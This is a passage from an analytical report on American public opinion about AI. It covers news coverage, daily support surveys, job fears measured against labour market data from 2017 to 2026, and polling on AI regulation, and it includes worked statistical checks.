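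AI coverage shrank after 1987, when funding and enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It began to rise steeply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz aren't sure why, but they point to advances in neural networks and to a front-page story about a meeting on the long-term future of AI, where Horvitz was one of the panel chairs. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

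Even so, the share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worry about jobs also increased sharply, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common. Hopes for AI in healthcare and education grew. The figures for loss of control are based on only 231 mentions in 30 years. If a fifth of those were errors, as was the case for mentions of military uses, about six a year were real.

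When coverage of AI grows, readers can see far more alarming articles even though the balance of optimism and pessimism stays the same. For example, if a newspaper goes from 100 articles about AI a year to 400, and 20% are pessimistic in both years, the number of pessimistic articles rises from 20 to 80. If the share mentioning loss of control also triples, from 2% to 6%, the number of those articles rises from 2 to 24.

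Poll results have not tracked the amount or tone of news coverage of AI. In 1987, American opinion leaned about two to one against AI, while New York Times coverage was at least two to one in favour. By 2015, after coverage had dwindled and then soared, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good had hardly changed. Two polls 28 years apart could miss a rise and fall in between, and most Americans don't read the New York Times. But if the paper's coverage was typical, neither its optimism nor its growth had much lasting effect on public opinion.

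Fast and Horvitz couldn't test for such an effect because they used the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion. They did check one result against Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. They trained a statistical model on the rated paragraphs to recognise fears of losing control, and found that these fears followed a similar trend on Reddit. However, Reddit users often discuss news stories, so they may have been repeating what they had read. Reddit users and journalists may also have been reacting to the same events.

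The choice of search words also limits the results. In summaries of articles from 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz found no worry about AI taking jobs until the early 1980s. Twenty years earlier, reporters had written a great deal about machines taking jobs, but they called it "automation", which the search would have missed.

### A study that found a darker tone

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that argues against much regulation of technology, studied American newspaper coverage of technology from 1986 to 2013 and found that the tone had become more negative. Coverage in the 1980s and early 1990s was largely favourable and focused on economic and military advantages. Later articles more often mentioned lost jobs, environmental damage, the decline of face-to-face contact and unfulfilled promises about technology.

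These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Fast and Horvitz. ITIF looked at technology in general, which includes smartphones and social networks, and some of its themes have little to do with AI. Coverage can also become more negative and still be optimistic overall, as it would if the ratio of favourable to unfavourable articles fell from five to one to two to one.

ITIF also found that companies making claims about AI were more likely to describe benefits, while government and civil society groups were more likely to describe problems. Coverage could therefore become more negative without journalists changing their own opinions, for example if they quoted campaigners more often.

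ITIF worries that slanted coverage leads the public, and then politicians, to favour unnecessary rules. On privacy, for example, it thinks news coverage has probably distorted the consumer surveys that lawmakers cite. But Americans' concern about privacy nearly doubled between 1970 and 1978, before ITIF's study begins. Concern was higher still in 1995, after a decade of technology coverage that ITIF itself found mostly favourable. Articles about privacy may have been more negative than the rest, but technology coverage as a whole became more negative too late to explain most of the rise.

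ITIF's findings cover only what newspapers printed. The foundation has an interest in blaming the press for public support for regulation, which is a reason to want separate evidence about how coverage affects readers. Instead of such evidence, it relies on the psychological theory of "hot cognition", which holds that people keep a running tally of emotional associations with a subject rather than a record of the facts. If the theory is right, coverage could affect opinion even among people who forget what they read.

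### Coverage after ChatGPT

Both of those studies end years before ChatGPT. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied 8,924 articles about AI published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language news outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used the AI models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify each article's moral and label its tone. North American articles were more likely to have morals about risk, greed and bias, and less likely to have ones about progress and cooperation.

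That could mean that North American journalists were especially alarmed about AI, or that they are negative about most things. To find out, Piper and Pearman had the models label 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, 1,000 from each region.

| Region | Negative articles about AI | Negative articles about other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| The other three regions | 12.8% to 14.7% | 14.9% to 24.5% |

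Coverage was more negative in North America than in the other regions, by about as much for other subjects as for AI. Within North America, coverage of AI was more favorable than coverage of other subjects. The articles on other subjects weren't a random sample of the news, because they came from the same search for "AI" and had only mentioned it in passing or contained the letters by accident (as in "Air India").

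Piper and Pearman also calculated that North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, and that the gap shrank to 5.0 points once they adjusted for tone. This adjustment is less convincing. An article warning about faked videos has a negative tone partly because it is a warning, so adjusting for tone also removes some of the caution the comparison was meant to measure.

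If American news is always fairly negative, its negativity can't explain why concern jumped in 2023. For coverage to explain the jump, its amount or tone must have changed. Piper and Pearman compare regions, not dates, but they cite a 2024 study by Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund that found AI coverage was becoming more negative. The old image of the thinking machine also survives in the news. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites research by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that news outlets often present AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control.

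News coverage and public opinion do favour similar uses of AI. In the North American articles, coverage was most negative about AI's role in politics and among the more positive about its role in healthcare. Similarly, the public welcomes AI in medical diagnosis and distrusts it where it threatens rights. Readers may have learned this distinction from the news, but journalists and readers could also decide independently that finding tumours is a better use of AI than faking speeches.

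Biały and colleagues go further and write that long-term research confirms that changes in tone influence public sentiment. However, several of the studies they describe, including one of 2,240 German newspaper articles, measured the articles and not the people who read them.

### A survey every day

If a news story changes people's minds, the effect should show up within days, so an annual poll is a poor way to look for it. Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has surveyed 11 new American adults every day since 18 April 2024. Respondents say how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". *Americans' Support for AI Development Measured Daily with Open Data* (Jones, 2025) scores the seven possible answers from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

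Support averaged about +1.0 in the first month and +1.5 a year later. Jones then predicted that it would reach +2.0 by April 2026. Instead it started to fall, and by mid-2026, when 8,551 people had taken part, it was down to about +0.5, still slightly favourable. (Jones writes that this fall took 25 months, but that is the length of the whole survey. The fall itself took a little over a year.)

Gallup and Quinnipiac both found more Americans expecting harm from AI in the spring of 2026 than a year before, which makes the change of direction believable. The size of the fall is less certain. Jones recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and fewer than 5% of his first-year respondents were 65 or older, compared with almost a quarter of American adults. Support fell faster among younger people. Jones estimates that the yearly trend was about 0.37 points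 worse for a 25-year-old than for a 65-year-old, so a sample with so few older people probably exaggerates the fall among adults as a whole.

Jones has not tested whether any named event moved support. A researcher could use his data for an event study, comparing average support before a news story with the average after it, but the study would detect only a large effect. Jones's figures for men and women imply that individual answers have a standard deviation of about 1.65, so the margin of error for the average of n people is 1.96 × 1.65/√n.

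| Time on each side of the event | People on each side | Margin for each average | Margin for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11 | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| 1 week | 77 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 30 days | 330 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Jones reports a margin of only about 0.05 for his first 30 days, which is too narrow for 330 people whose answers vary this much. Support rose by about 0.5 points in the first year. A single story would have to change opinion by more than that to be detectable in a comparison of weeks. In a comparison of months, it would need to change opinion by half as much, and the change would have to last. Most stories could have a real but brief effect that the data would not show.

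Jones estimates that the turning point was 18 April 2025, with a standard error of 19 days and a 95% range from about 12 March to 25 May. In that period OpenAI released a popular image generator and share prices slumped after the United States announced new tariffs, but dozens of other events would fit equally well. The reversal was also gradual, which suggests that many influences built up over time. The estimated date is exactly a year after the survey began and is also the day on which Jones's first analysis ended. That is probably a coincidence, but it would be worth checking whether the recruitment of respondents changed then.

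### Attention and opinion

The evidence that coverage affects attention is stronger than the evidence that it affects which side people take. Pew's surveys asked about both awareness and concern:

| Survey | Had heard or read a lot about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| July and August 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 50% |

Concern rose by 14 points in the first period and fell by 2 in the second, even though awareness grew twice as much in the second. If hearing more about AI were enough to turn people against it, concern should have kept rising. More favourable news after 2023 could have cancelled the effect, but the studies of tone show little sign of that.

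*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) draws a similar distinction, using a statistical model of how survey answers depend on one another. Awareness of AI was linked to how much information people came across, while support for regulation was more closely linked to trust and perceived risk. This evidence is correlational, and news coverage could itself change how risky AI seems.

People can also hear about AI without thinking it important. In 1974, Californians strongly disliked data banks but thought and talked much less about the privacy of records than about the energy crisis, which had dominated the news that winter. The coverage may well have made people think more about the energy crisis, but they had formed a firm view of data banks without thinking about them much.

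The news can also give people reasons for their opinions. Jones invites his respondents to explain their answers, and 5,965 have done so. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity multiplied by about 6.5 each year. If 1% of explanations mentioned them at the start, about 6% would have done so a year later. Hardly anyone can see how much water a data centre uses, so most of these people must have learned about it from the news, social media or other people. But someone who already disliked AI could have adopted the argument without becoming more opposed to AI.

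### What an experiment would have to show

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read or watch anything about AI, so they can't establish whether coverage influences attitudes or the reverse. Worried people may seek out alarming stories, and editors may print more of them when readers are worried. An experiment avoids this problem by giving one random group an article about AI and another an article about something else, then comparing their answers. To separate attention from opinion, researchers would need to ask people both how important they think AI is and whether they support its development.

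News coverage would need to have a fairly large effect to explain the rise in worry about AI in 2023. If worry follows a bell curve, a rise from 38% to 52% means that average worry grew by about 0.36 standard deviations. Few of the field programmes in the review that Gnambs and Appel cite changed attitudes by that much, and a single article is unlikely to change them more than a whole programme.

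Repeated coverage might, depending on how long each effect lasts. Suppose that one alarming story a week raises worry by 0.2 standard deviations, and that half of the accumulated effect disappears before the next story. After many weeks, worry just after each story levels off at

0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 standard deviations above where it started

which would be enough to explain the jump. If the stories stopped, less than a tenth of the effect would remain after four weeks. An experiment that questions people only minutes after they read an article can't distinguish this from a lasting change of mind, so researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later.

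Given this example, the concern that has stayed high in Pew's polls since 2023 may not be settled opinion. A steady supply of alarming stories could keep concern high even if the effect of each one wore off within weeks. AI has been in the news throughout this period, so the polls have not yet shown what happens to concern when there is little coverage.

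## Job fears and the labour market, 2017 to 2026

The effect of unemployment on fear of machines is easier to test than the effect of news coverage, because American unemployment has changed a great deal since 2017, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. It averaged 4.4% in 2017, rose to 8.1% in 2020, during the pandemic, and fell to 3.6% by 2022. If fear of machines depends on unemployment, it should have risen and fallen with it.

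### The polls of 2017

In May 2017 Pew asked 4,135 American adults to imagine a future in which robots and computers could do many of the jobs people do now. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reports that 72% were worried about this future and 33% were enthusiastic. Pew asked about the two feelings separately, so at least 5% had both. About three quarters thought the scenario realistic, and a similar share expected it to make economic inequality much worse. The scenario was hypothetical, so the 72% doesn't show how many people expected it soon.

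People were much less worried about their own jobs. Gallup (2017) asked a random half of 1,127 workers how likely new technology was to eliminate their job within five years. Only 13% thought it very or somewhat likely.

The same contrast, known as the own-job gap, appears within single surveys. In a mail survey of 3,297 adults that autumn, Northeastern University and Gallup found that 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, but only 23% of workers worried about losing their own job to new technology. In Germany and the United States, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found a majority saw automation as a major threat to overall employment, while a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. An early example may be Louis Harris's 1965 poll, in which 8% of Americans said automation threatened them at work.

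Many people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs still expected it to have a good effect overall. In the Northeastern survey, 76% of adults thought AI would fundamentally change how people live and work within ten years, and 77% of those, or about 59% of all adults, thought the effect would be positive. Since 73% expected a net loss of jobs, at least 32% must have expected both.

### Why people fear more for other people's jobs

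The gap between the share of people who expect job losses overall and the share who expect to lose their own job is partly arithmetic. If machines eliminate one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs will be right, and so will the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. A large gap therefore does not prove that people are deceiving themselves.

Pollsters also tend to ask about different periods. Pew's recent question about jobs in general covers the next 20 years, while Gallup usually asks workers about the next five. In 2017 Gallup asked half its sample about five years and the other half about 20. In the 20-year group, 26% thought their job was likely to disappear, twice the share in the five-year group. Many older workers could also expect to retire before a machine could replace them.

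To find out whether workers are too optimistic, we can turn their answers into a forecast. Suppose that "very likely" means an 80% chance, "somewhat likely" 50%, "not too likely" 15% and "not at all likely" 2%. The answers about the next 20 years then imply that technology would eliminate

0.08 × 80% + 0.18 × 50% + 0.27 × 15% + 0.45 × 2% ≈ 20%

of the workers' jobs. A well-known estimate of the time put up to 47% of American jobs at risk. But Rugaber (2017), in *AP-NORC poll*, cites a newer report in which only one worker in five was in an occupation likely to shrink by 2030. Workers look complacent beside the first estimate and reasonable beside the second.

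Optimism is easier to detect when workers and outsiders judge the same jobs, because arithmetic can't explain their disagreement. Large majorities of Pew's respondents expected machines to do most of the work of fast-food staff and insurance claims processors within their lifetimes, and in the AP-NORC poll three quarters saw at least some likelihood that automation would replace many retail workers. Although workers in hospitality and retail saw more risk than teachers did, Smith and Anderson found that majorities across a range of occupations expected no significant effect on their own job.

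Either the insiders are optimistic about themselves, as people often are about illness and accidents, or they know something that outsiders don't. A shop assistant, for example, knows how much of the day is spent calming angry customers and finding lost deliveries, while an outsider may think only of working the till.

Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* reports that in 2025, 56% of Dutch workers who used AI at work thought it could do at least part of their job, compared with 37% of those who didn't use it. If better knowledge were the main reason for the gap, the workers who used AI should have been less likely to think this. People in jobs that suit AI are more likely to use it, which would explain some of the difference, but the result still doesn't support the idea that workers feel safe because they understand AI's limits.

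The Dutch survey also shows that results depend on what counts as losing a job to AI. Only 4% of workers thought AI could take over their job completely, but another 41% thought it could do part of it. About three quarters of Dutch adults expected AI to end certain jobs.

### The pandemic as a test

Gallup has asked American workers since 1997 whether they worry about being laid off, and since 2017 whether they worry that technology will make their job obsolete. Gallup (2023) gives both series:

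| August of | Worried about being laid off | Worried that technology will make their job obsolete | Average US unemployment that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19% | 13% | 4.4% |
| 2018 | 18% | 15% | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 15% | 17% | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27% | not asked | 8.1% |
| 2021 | 18% | 15% | 5.3% |
| 2023 | 20% | 22% | 3.6% |

Fear of layoffs closely follows the labour market. It rose from 15% in August 2008 to 31% a year later, during the financial crisis. It then stayed between 26% and 30% until 2013 and fell to 19% in 2014. It jumped again in 2020 but had almost returned to normal by the following summer.

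Fear of obsolescence did not behave like this. It was slightly lower in 2021 than in 2019, even though unemployment was still higher and many firms had bought machines to cover for sick workers. Gallup left the question out of its 2020 survey, so a brief rise could have gone unrecorded. (In 2017 the wording was also slightly different, "obsolete or unnecessary", which makes the first figure less comparable.)

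A poll about jobs in general also went against the employment explanation. Morning Consult's *Americans -- Especially Democrats, High Earners and the Highly Educated -- Are Warming Up* (2021) reports that the share of Americans who expected automation to reduce job opportunities fell from 59% in May 2018 to 48% in May 2021, although unemployment was about 2 points higher in 2021. The share who thought they would lose their own job to automation stayed at about one in five.

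Some of that fall may have been political. The share of Democrats expecting fewer opportunities dropped from 58% to 40%, and a Democrat had just become president, which tends to make the party's supporters more hopeful about the economy. Either way, Americans were no more afraid of machines a year after one of the sharpest employment shocks on record.

Workers' fear that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose in 2023, when jobs were plentiful. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) reports a 7-point rise since 2021, and this was the only one of six job worries to increase significantly. If the 2021 sample was as small as the 2023 one (491 workers), the margin of error on the change is between 5 and 6 points, so the rise is only just outside it.

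The breakdown by education is more convincing. Worry among college graduates rose from 8% to 20%, while among other workers it barely changed from 24%. Robots in warehouses had threatened people without degrees, but ChatGPT could write reports and computer code. Graduates' worry about machines grew without any general rise in fear of layoffs, which suggests they were responding to what the new software might later do to their work.

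### The rise in job fears to 2026

Fears for jobs in general have since risen as well. McClain and Park report that the share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years went from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, so the increase in pessimism came mostly from people who had expected little difference or weren't sure.

| Age | Expected fewer jobs, 2024 | Expected fewer jobs, 2026 |
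|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

Pessimism rose most among adults under 30, by 12 points, and their general concern about AI also rose most in these years. But they are only about a fifth of adults, so they contributed about 2.4 points (0.20 × 12) of the 7-point national rise. Pessimism also rose somewhat among people over 65, most of whom don't have jobs.

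In 2026, 79% of respondents to the annual Bentley-Gallup survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Part of that increase reversed a small fall from an earlier 75%. Among adults under 30, the share rose by 13 points in a year, to 75%, and among those aged 45 to 59 it rose by 9 points, to 84%.

Workers' fears for their own jobs rose less. The share who thought their job was very or somewhat likely to disappear within five years rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The 2026 figure comes from Gallup's February survey of 23,717 employees, a sample large enough that the 3-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2026 share was still only 5 points higher than in 2017.

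The share of workers who think it very likely that they will lose their job to technology within five years has barely changed. It was 4% in 2017, and Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, puts it at 3% to 4% in most of Gallup's surveys between 2023 and early 2026. The growth in job fears has therefore been mainly among workers who think it somewhat likely.

### Layoffs and hiring in 2026

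The labour market of 2026 was weak in an unusual way, with few layoffs and little hiring. Sellers (2026) reports in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* that unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, but only as the labour force shrank by 178,000 people. Employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month since September. The average spell of unemployment reached 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021.

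AI's measurable share of job losses was small. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off or discharged 1.9 million people in March 2026, so the monthly average attributed to AI was roughly a quarter of 1% of that month's total.

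The Goldman count misses jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. It could also be too high, since companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Using a separate model, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, while data centre construction was adding jobs elsewhere.

A person who followed the news would have formed a very different impression, because most layoffs are never announced publicly and AI was cited much more often for those that were. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. By October the number had fallen to 1,265.

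Young people had a more specific reason to worry. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers to compare jobs with many tasks that AI can do and jobs with few. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. But by June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

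This shortfall has not clearly turned into unemployment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined government survey data for June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change this result.

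Both findings can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a teaching assistant isn't counted among workers in jobs exposed to AI, but isn't counted as unemployed either. That graduate could easily conclude that AI is destroying jobs, while a poll analyst who looked only at the unemployment rate would see no reason for that belief.

The entry-level gap can explain only part of the rise in pessimism. It had widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and his colleagues first documented it in August 2025, which fits the jump among young adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey. But people over 30, whose employment had not suffered in the same way, accounted for about two thirds of the national increase in Pew's series.

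### Workers closest to AI

Comparing individuals gives a more direct test of whether exposure to machines changes attitudes. Kemp (2026), in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, reports that 23% of employees whose organisation had adopted AI thought their job likely to disappear within five years. Since 41% of employees were in such organisations and the overall figure was 18%, the share among everyone else must have been about

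(18 − 0.41 × 23) / 0.59 ≈ 15%

Employees in organisations that had adopted AI were also more likely to say that their employer was cutting staff (23% against 16%), but more of them said it was hiring as well (34% against 28%). Having more of both could make people nervous even where the workforce is growing.

Makridis found that people who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their job as those who used it a few times a month or year. This is further evidence against the familiarity hypothesis. Fear was also higher in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks, and that difference began to widen in early 2026. Frequent users tend to work in these occupations, so using AI may not be the cause of their fear.

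Employers' behaviour also seems to matter. In Makridis's comparison of the same workers at different dates, the link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points weaker among those who felt most respected at work and 11.1 points weaker among those who most felt that their organisation cared about them. Nangle's disbelieving insurance clerks of 1958 had likewise been the least ready for change. Workers using the same software may expect either easier jobs or redundancy, depending on whether they trust their managers.

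The workers who fear AI most are apparently not the ones losing their jobs. James and Pendell (2026), in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, found that 62% of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of people still employed. The difference held after they accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. Employers may value people who use AI, or the jobs where people use it may have been safer. Either way, frequent users can't be afraid mainly because their own group is laid off at a higher rate.

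People at risk also disagree about what government should do. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) distinguished policies that compensate people who lose out from policies that slow the technology down. Workers generally viewed new technology at work favourably and had little wish to slow it. Those who were concerned about it did want it slowed, according to both correlational and experimental evidence. Neither workers' measured risk nor their concern was closely related to their demand for compensation. Someone who expects a machine to take their job may care more about keeping the job than about the size of the unemployment benefit.

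### Experiments that tell people about job risk

Comparisons between workers can't show what causes their attitudes, because people in jobs exposed to automation also differ from others in education, income and politics. The political scientist Baobao Zhang avoided this problem in three experiments, published as "No Rage Against the Machines". She gave some respondents information about jobs that automation could eliminate and compared their answers with those of respondents who had not received it.

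Reading evidence that automation was the greater risk to American jobs changed people's beliefs about the threat but not the policies they wanted. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that respondents kept their views on immigration and trade after reading it. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), Zhang also found no increase in support for policies that would prepare workers for future disruption.

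In an experiment in Germany and the United States, Arntz and colleagues told people what research has found about the likely effects of automation on jobs. This made respondents less worried on average, so the public had been more pessimistic than the research. The information moved policy demands in opposite directions, depending on what people had believed beforehand. An average effect of zero can hide such differences.

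In another experiment, fear of automation did make workers want higher taxes and more redistribution, according to *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column by economists reposted on Naked Capitalism. The workers also planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation.

This is hard to reconcile with the weak demand for compensation that Gallego and colleagues found, but the studies differed in policies, samples and information. People can also support redistribution because they think it is fair, while retraining requires workers to do something. The safest conclusion is that news of a threat to jobs readily changes what people expect, at least for a while, but its effect on their politics is much less predictable.

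### Losses suffered, losses seen and losses forecast

People who have lost work to a machine do expect more of the same. In Pew's 2017 survey, 6% of adults said that an employer had replaced them with a machine or program, or had cut their pay or hours for that reason. Among these people, 57% expected machines to do most of their job within their lifetimes, compared with 28% of other workers. But there were too few of them to affect the total much. Their experience added about

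0.06 × (57 − 28) ≈ 1.7 points

to the 30% of all workers who expected this. Such losses don't appear to have become common since. In early 2026, James and Pendell asked laid-off workers to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs, and 1% named AI or automation as the main cause. Some of the 99% may have lost their jobs to AI without knowing it, if the employer spoke only of "restructuring". But people can't become afraid of AI because of a layoff that they blame on something else.

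Job losses that people see around them could influence many more people. The share of employees who said their employer was reducing its workforce nearly tripled between the spring of 2022 and the summer of 2025, then held steady at about 21%. The Ohio news site Mahoning Matters cites a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which only 28% of workers said it was a good time to look for a quality job, down from nearly 70% in mid-2022. Yet in the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs did not rise between 2023 and 2025. It rose the following year, after the share of employees reporting cuts had levelled off.

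Forecasts of job losses fit the timing better than actual losses do. Graduates' fear of obsolescence rose within months of ChatGPT's release, before it could have put many of them out of work. In 2026 prominent figures warned about young people in particular. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, said that year's graduates could face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Young adults became much more pessimistic, although the predicted jump in unemployment had not appeared by August. People over 65 were also very unlikely to be reacting to losing their own jobs.

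The layoffs that companies blamed on AI may have made those forecasts more believable. Bentley and Gallup ran their survey in May 2026, the month of the record announcements, and Pew ran its own in late June. If the headlines mattered, pessimism should fall in the next surveys, as long as announcements stay near October's level. If pessimism stays high, people were probably responding to the longer-term forecasts.

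A recession would make the causes much harder to separate. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. If they do so again, workers will lose jobs to AI and to weak demand at the same time, and many won't know which one caused their layoff. The officials who blamed automation for the unemployment of 1961 had the same difficulty. Gallup's questions about layoffs and obsolescence would be especially useful in a recession, because Gallup asked only about layoffs in 2020, when the economy last lost jobs on that scale.

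## Public support for regulating AI, 2017 to 2026

People who expect AI to destroy jobs don't necessarily want the government to intervene, so fear for jobs is a poor guide to support for regulation. Polls that ask about regulation directly have usually found, since 2017, that far more Americans favour limits on AI than oppose them. The margin varies greatly with the question, though, and pollsters have repeated only a few questions.

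### The questions and their results

In May 2017 Smith and Anderson asked Pew's respondents which policies they would support if robots and computers could do many human jobs, including one that would limit machines mainly to work that is dangerous or unhealthy for people. A year later the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether they agreed with the Eurobarometer's statement about careful management. The detailed results are in Appendix C of their report.

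Later pollsters asked about the government's record. Quinnipiac University asked in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and repeated the question eleven months later (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Respondents to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey (*Artificial Intelligence* topline report, 2026) could say that the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. The Center Square, a news service, gave registered voters the same three choices. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) summarises a similar Pew question from 2024.

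Other questions address regulation less directly. A Fox News poll, which RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares with an earlier one, asked voters whether they trusted the federal government to regulate AI properly. The 2026 Eurobarometer asked Europeans to choose between careful regulation, even if it constrains developers, and as few restrictions as possible. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the speed of AI development for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

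| Date | Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Smith and Anderson | Limit machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs | 85% in favour |
| 2018 | *Appendix C* | AI and robots need careful management | 82% agreed |
| 2023, then January 2026 | RealClearPolling | Confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly | 39%, then 36% |
| 2024 | Bevan | Has government gone too far or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
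| April 2025, then March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | No: 69%, then 74% |
| February–March, then June–July 2026 | Annenberg | Too little, too much or about right? | Too little: 65%, then 68% |
| June 2026 | The Center Square | Too little, too much or about right? | 45% too little, 13% too much |
| 2026 | Eurobarometer | Careful regulation or few restrictions? | 80% careful regulation, 15% few restrictions |
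| September 2026 | AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast |

Only the three rows with two dates show a trend. Quinnipiac's 2025 poll had a margin of error of 2.5 points. If the 2026 margin was similar, the margin on the difference is about 3.5 points, so the 5-point rise is probably real. Most of the rise may have come from people forming an opinion, because the share without one fell from 16% to 13%.

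Quinnipiac's question has no separate answer for people who want fewer rules, so they would have to say that the government is doing enough, the same answer as people who are content with the current rules. Annenberg's question has a separate answer for each group. In the summer of 2026, 22% of adults said they were content with the amount of regulation, and only 8% said there was too much.

Annenberg's survey is also a panel that reinterviewed 1,241 people after about four months, so it can show whether individuals changed their minds. On average they moved 3.4 points toward "too little", but the range of uncertainty ran from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 7.1, so there was no detectable change. Among the same people, opposition to new data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI) in their own area rose sharply, from 49% to 61%.

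Annenberg published the correlation between people's first and second answers for four of its questions, but not for the one about regulation. It was 0.55 for data centres and 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country. On an evenly divided question with two answers, a correlation of r means that a share (1 + r)/2 of people give the same answer twice, so the 13 in 20 that Converse found in the 1950s corresponds to a correlation of 0.30. In his simplified model, the correlation also equals the share of people with fixed views, which would be 55% to 64% of Annenberg's respondents, compared with 30% of Converse's. The comparison is rough because Annenberg offered more than two answers and waited only four months, but it suggests that most people's opinions about AI aren't random.

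Pollsters get unusually consistent answers when they ask whether AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% thought so in February, close to AP-NORC's 64% in September. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and Fox News found 59% among registered voters in January. These answers do not necessarily show support for regulation, since a person can think AI is moving too fast but want companies, not Congress, to slow it down.

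### How far the wording matters

Annenberg and The Center Square asked nearly the same question within weeks of each other, yet their results for "too little" were 23 points apart. People without an opinion account for much of the gap. About 19% of The Center Square's sample chose none of the three answers, compared with about 1% of Annenberg's. Among people who did choose one, 56% in The Center Square's poll and 69% in Annenberg's said "too little", a gap of 13 points. Some of the remaining gap could be because one poll surveyed registered voters and the other surveyed all adults.

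Agreement that AI needs careful management is as uninformative in the United States as it was in Europe. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned respondents to see the statement about "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", and the wording made no detectable difference to their answers. In another experiment, they asked which machines and services use AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. For nine of the ten examples, from voice assistants to industrial robots, the answer depended on the term. People therefore pictured different machines depending on the term, but gave similar answers about whether they need careful management.

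About 93% of both Americans and Europeans who gave an opinion agreed that AI needs careful management. Among all respondents, agreement was lower in the US (82%) than in the 2017 Eurobarometer (88%) because more Americans answered "don't know" (12%, compared with 5% of Europeans).

### ITIF's criticisms of Pew and Blue Rose

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that blames the press for slanted coverage of technology, has also accused pollsters of asking loaded questions. Its *I Object, Your Honor* criticises Pew's 2017 survey for describing a future in which robots take over human work and then asking people how they felt about it. According to ITIF, the survey described robots taking over "most" of the jobs people do now, but Smith and Anderson's report on the survey says "many". If ITIF has the wording right, respondents were judging a more drastic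 future than the report suggests.

This is a good objection to the 85% figure. People who would limit machines to dangerous work once robots can do most jobs may not want that limit today. ITIF also complained that Pew asked whether inequality would get much worse instead of asking how it would change, and that Pew left out benefits such as cheaper goods.

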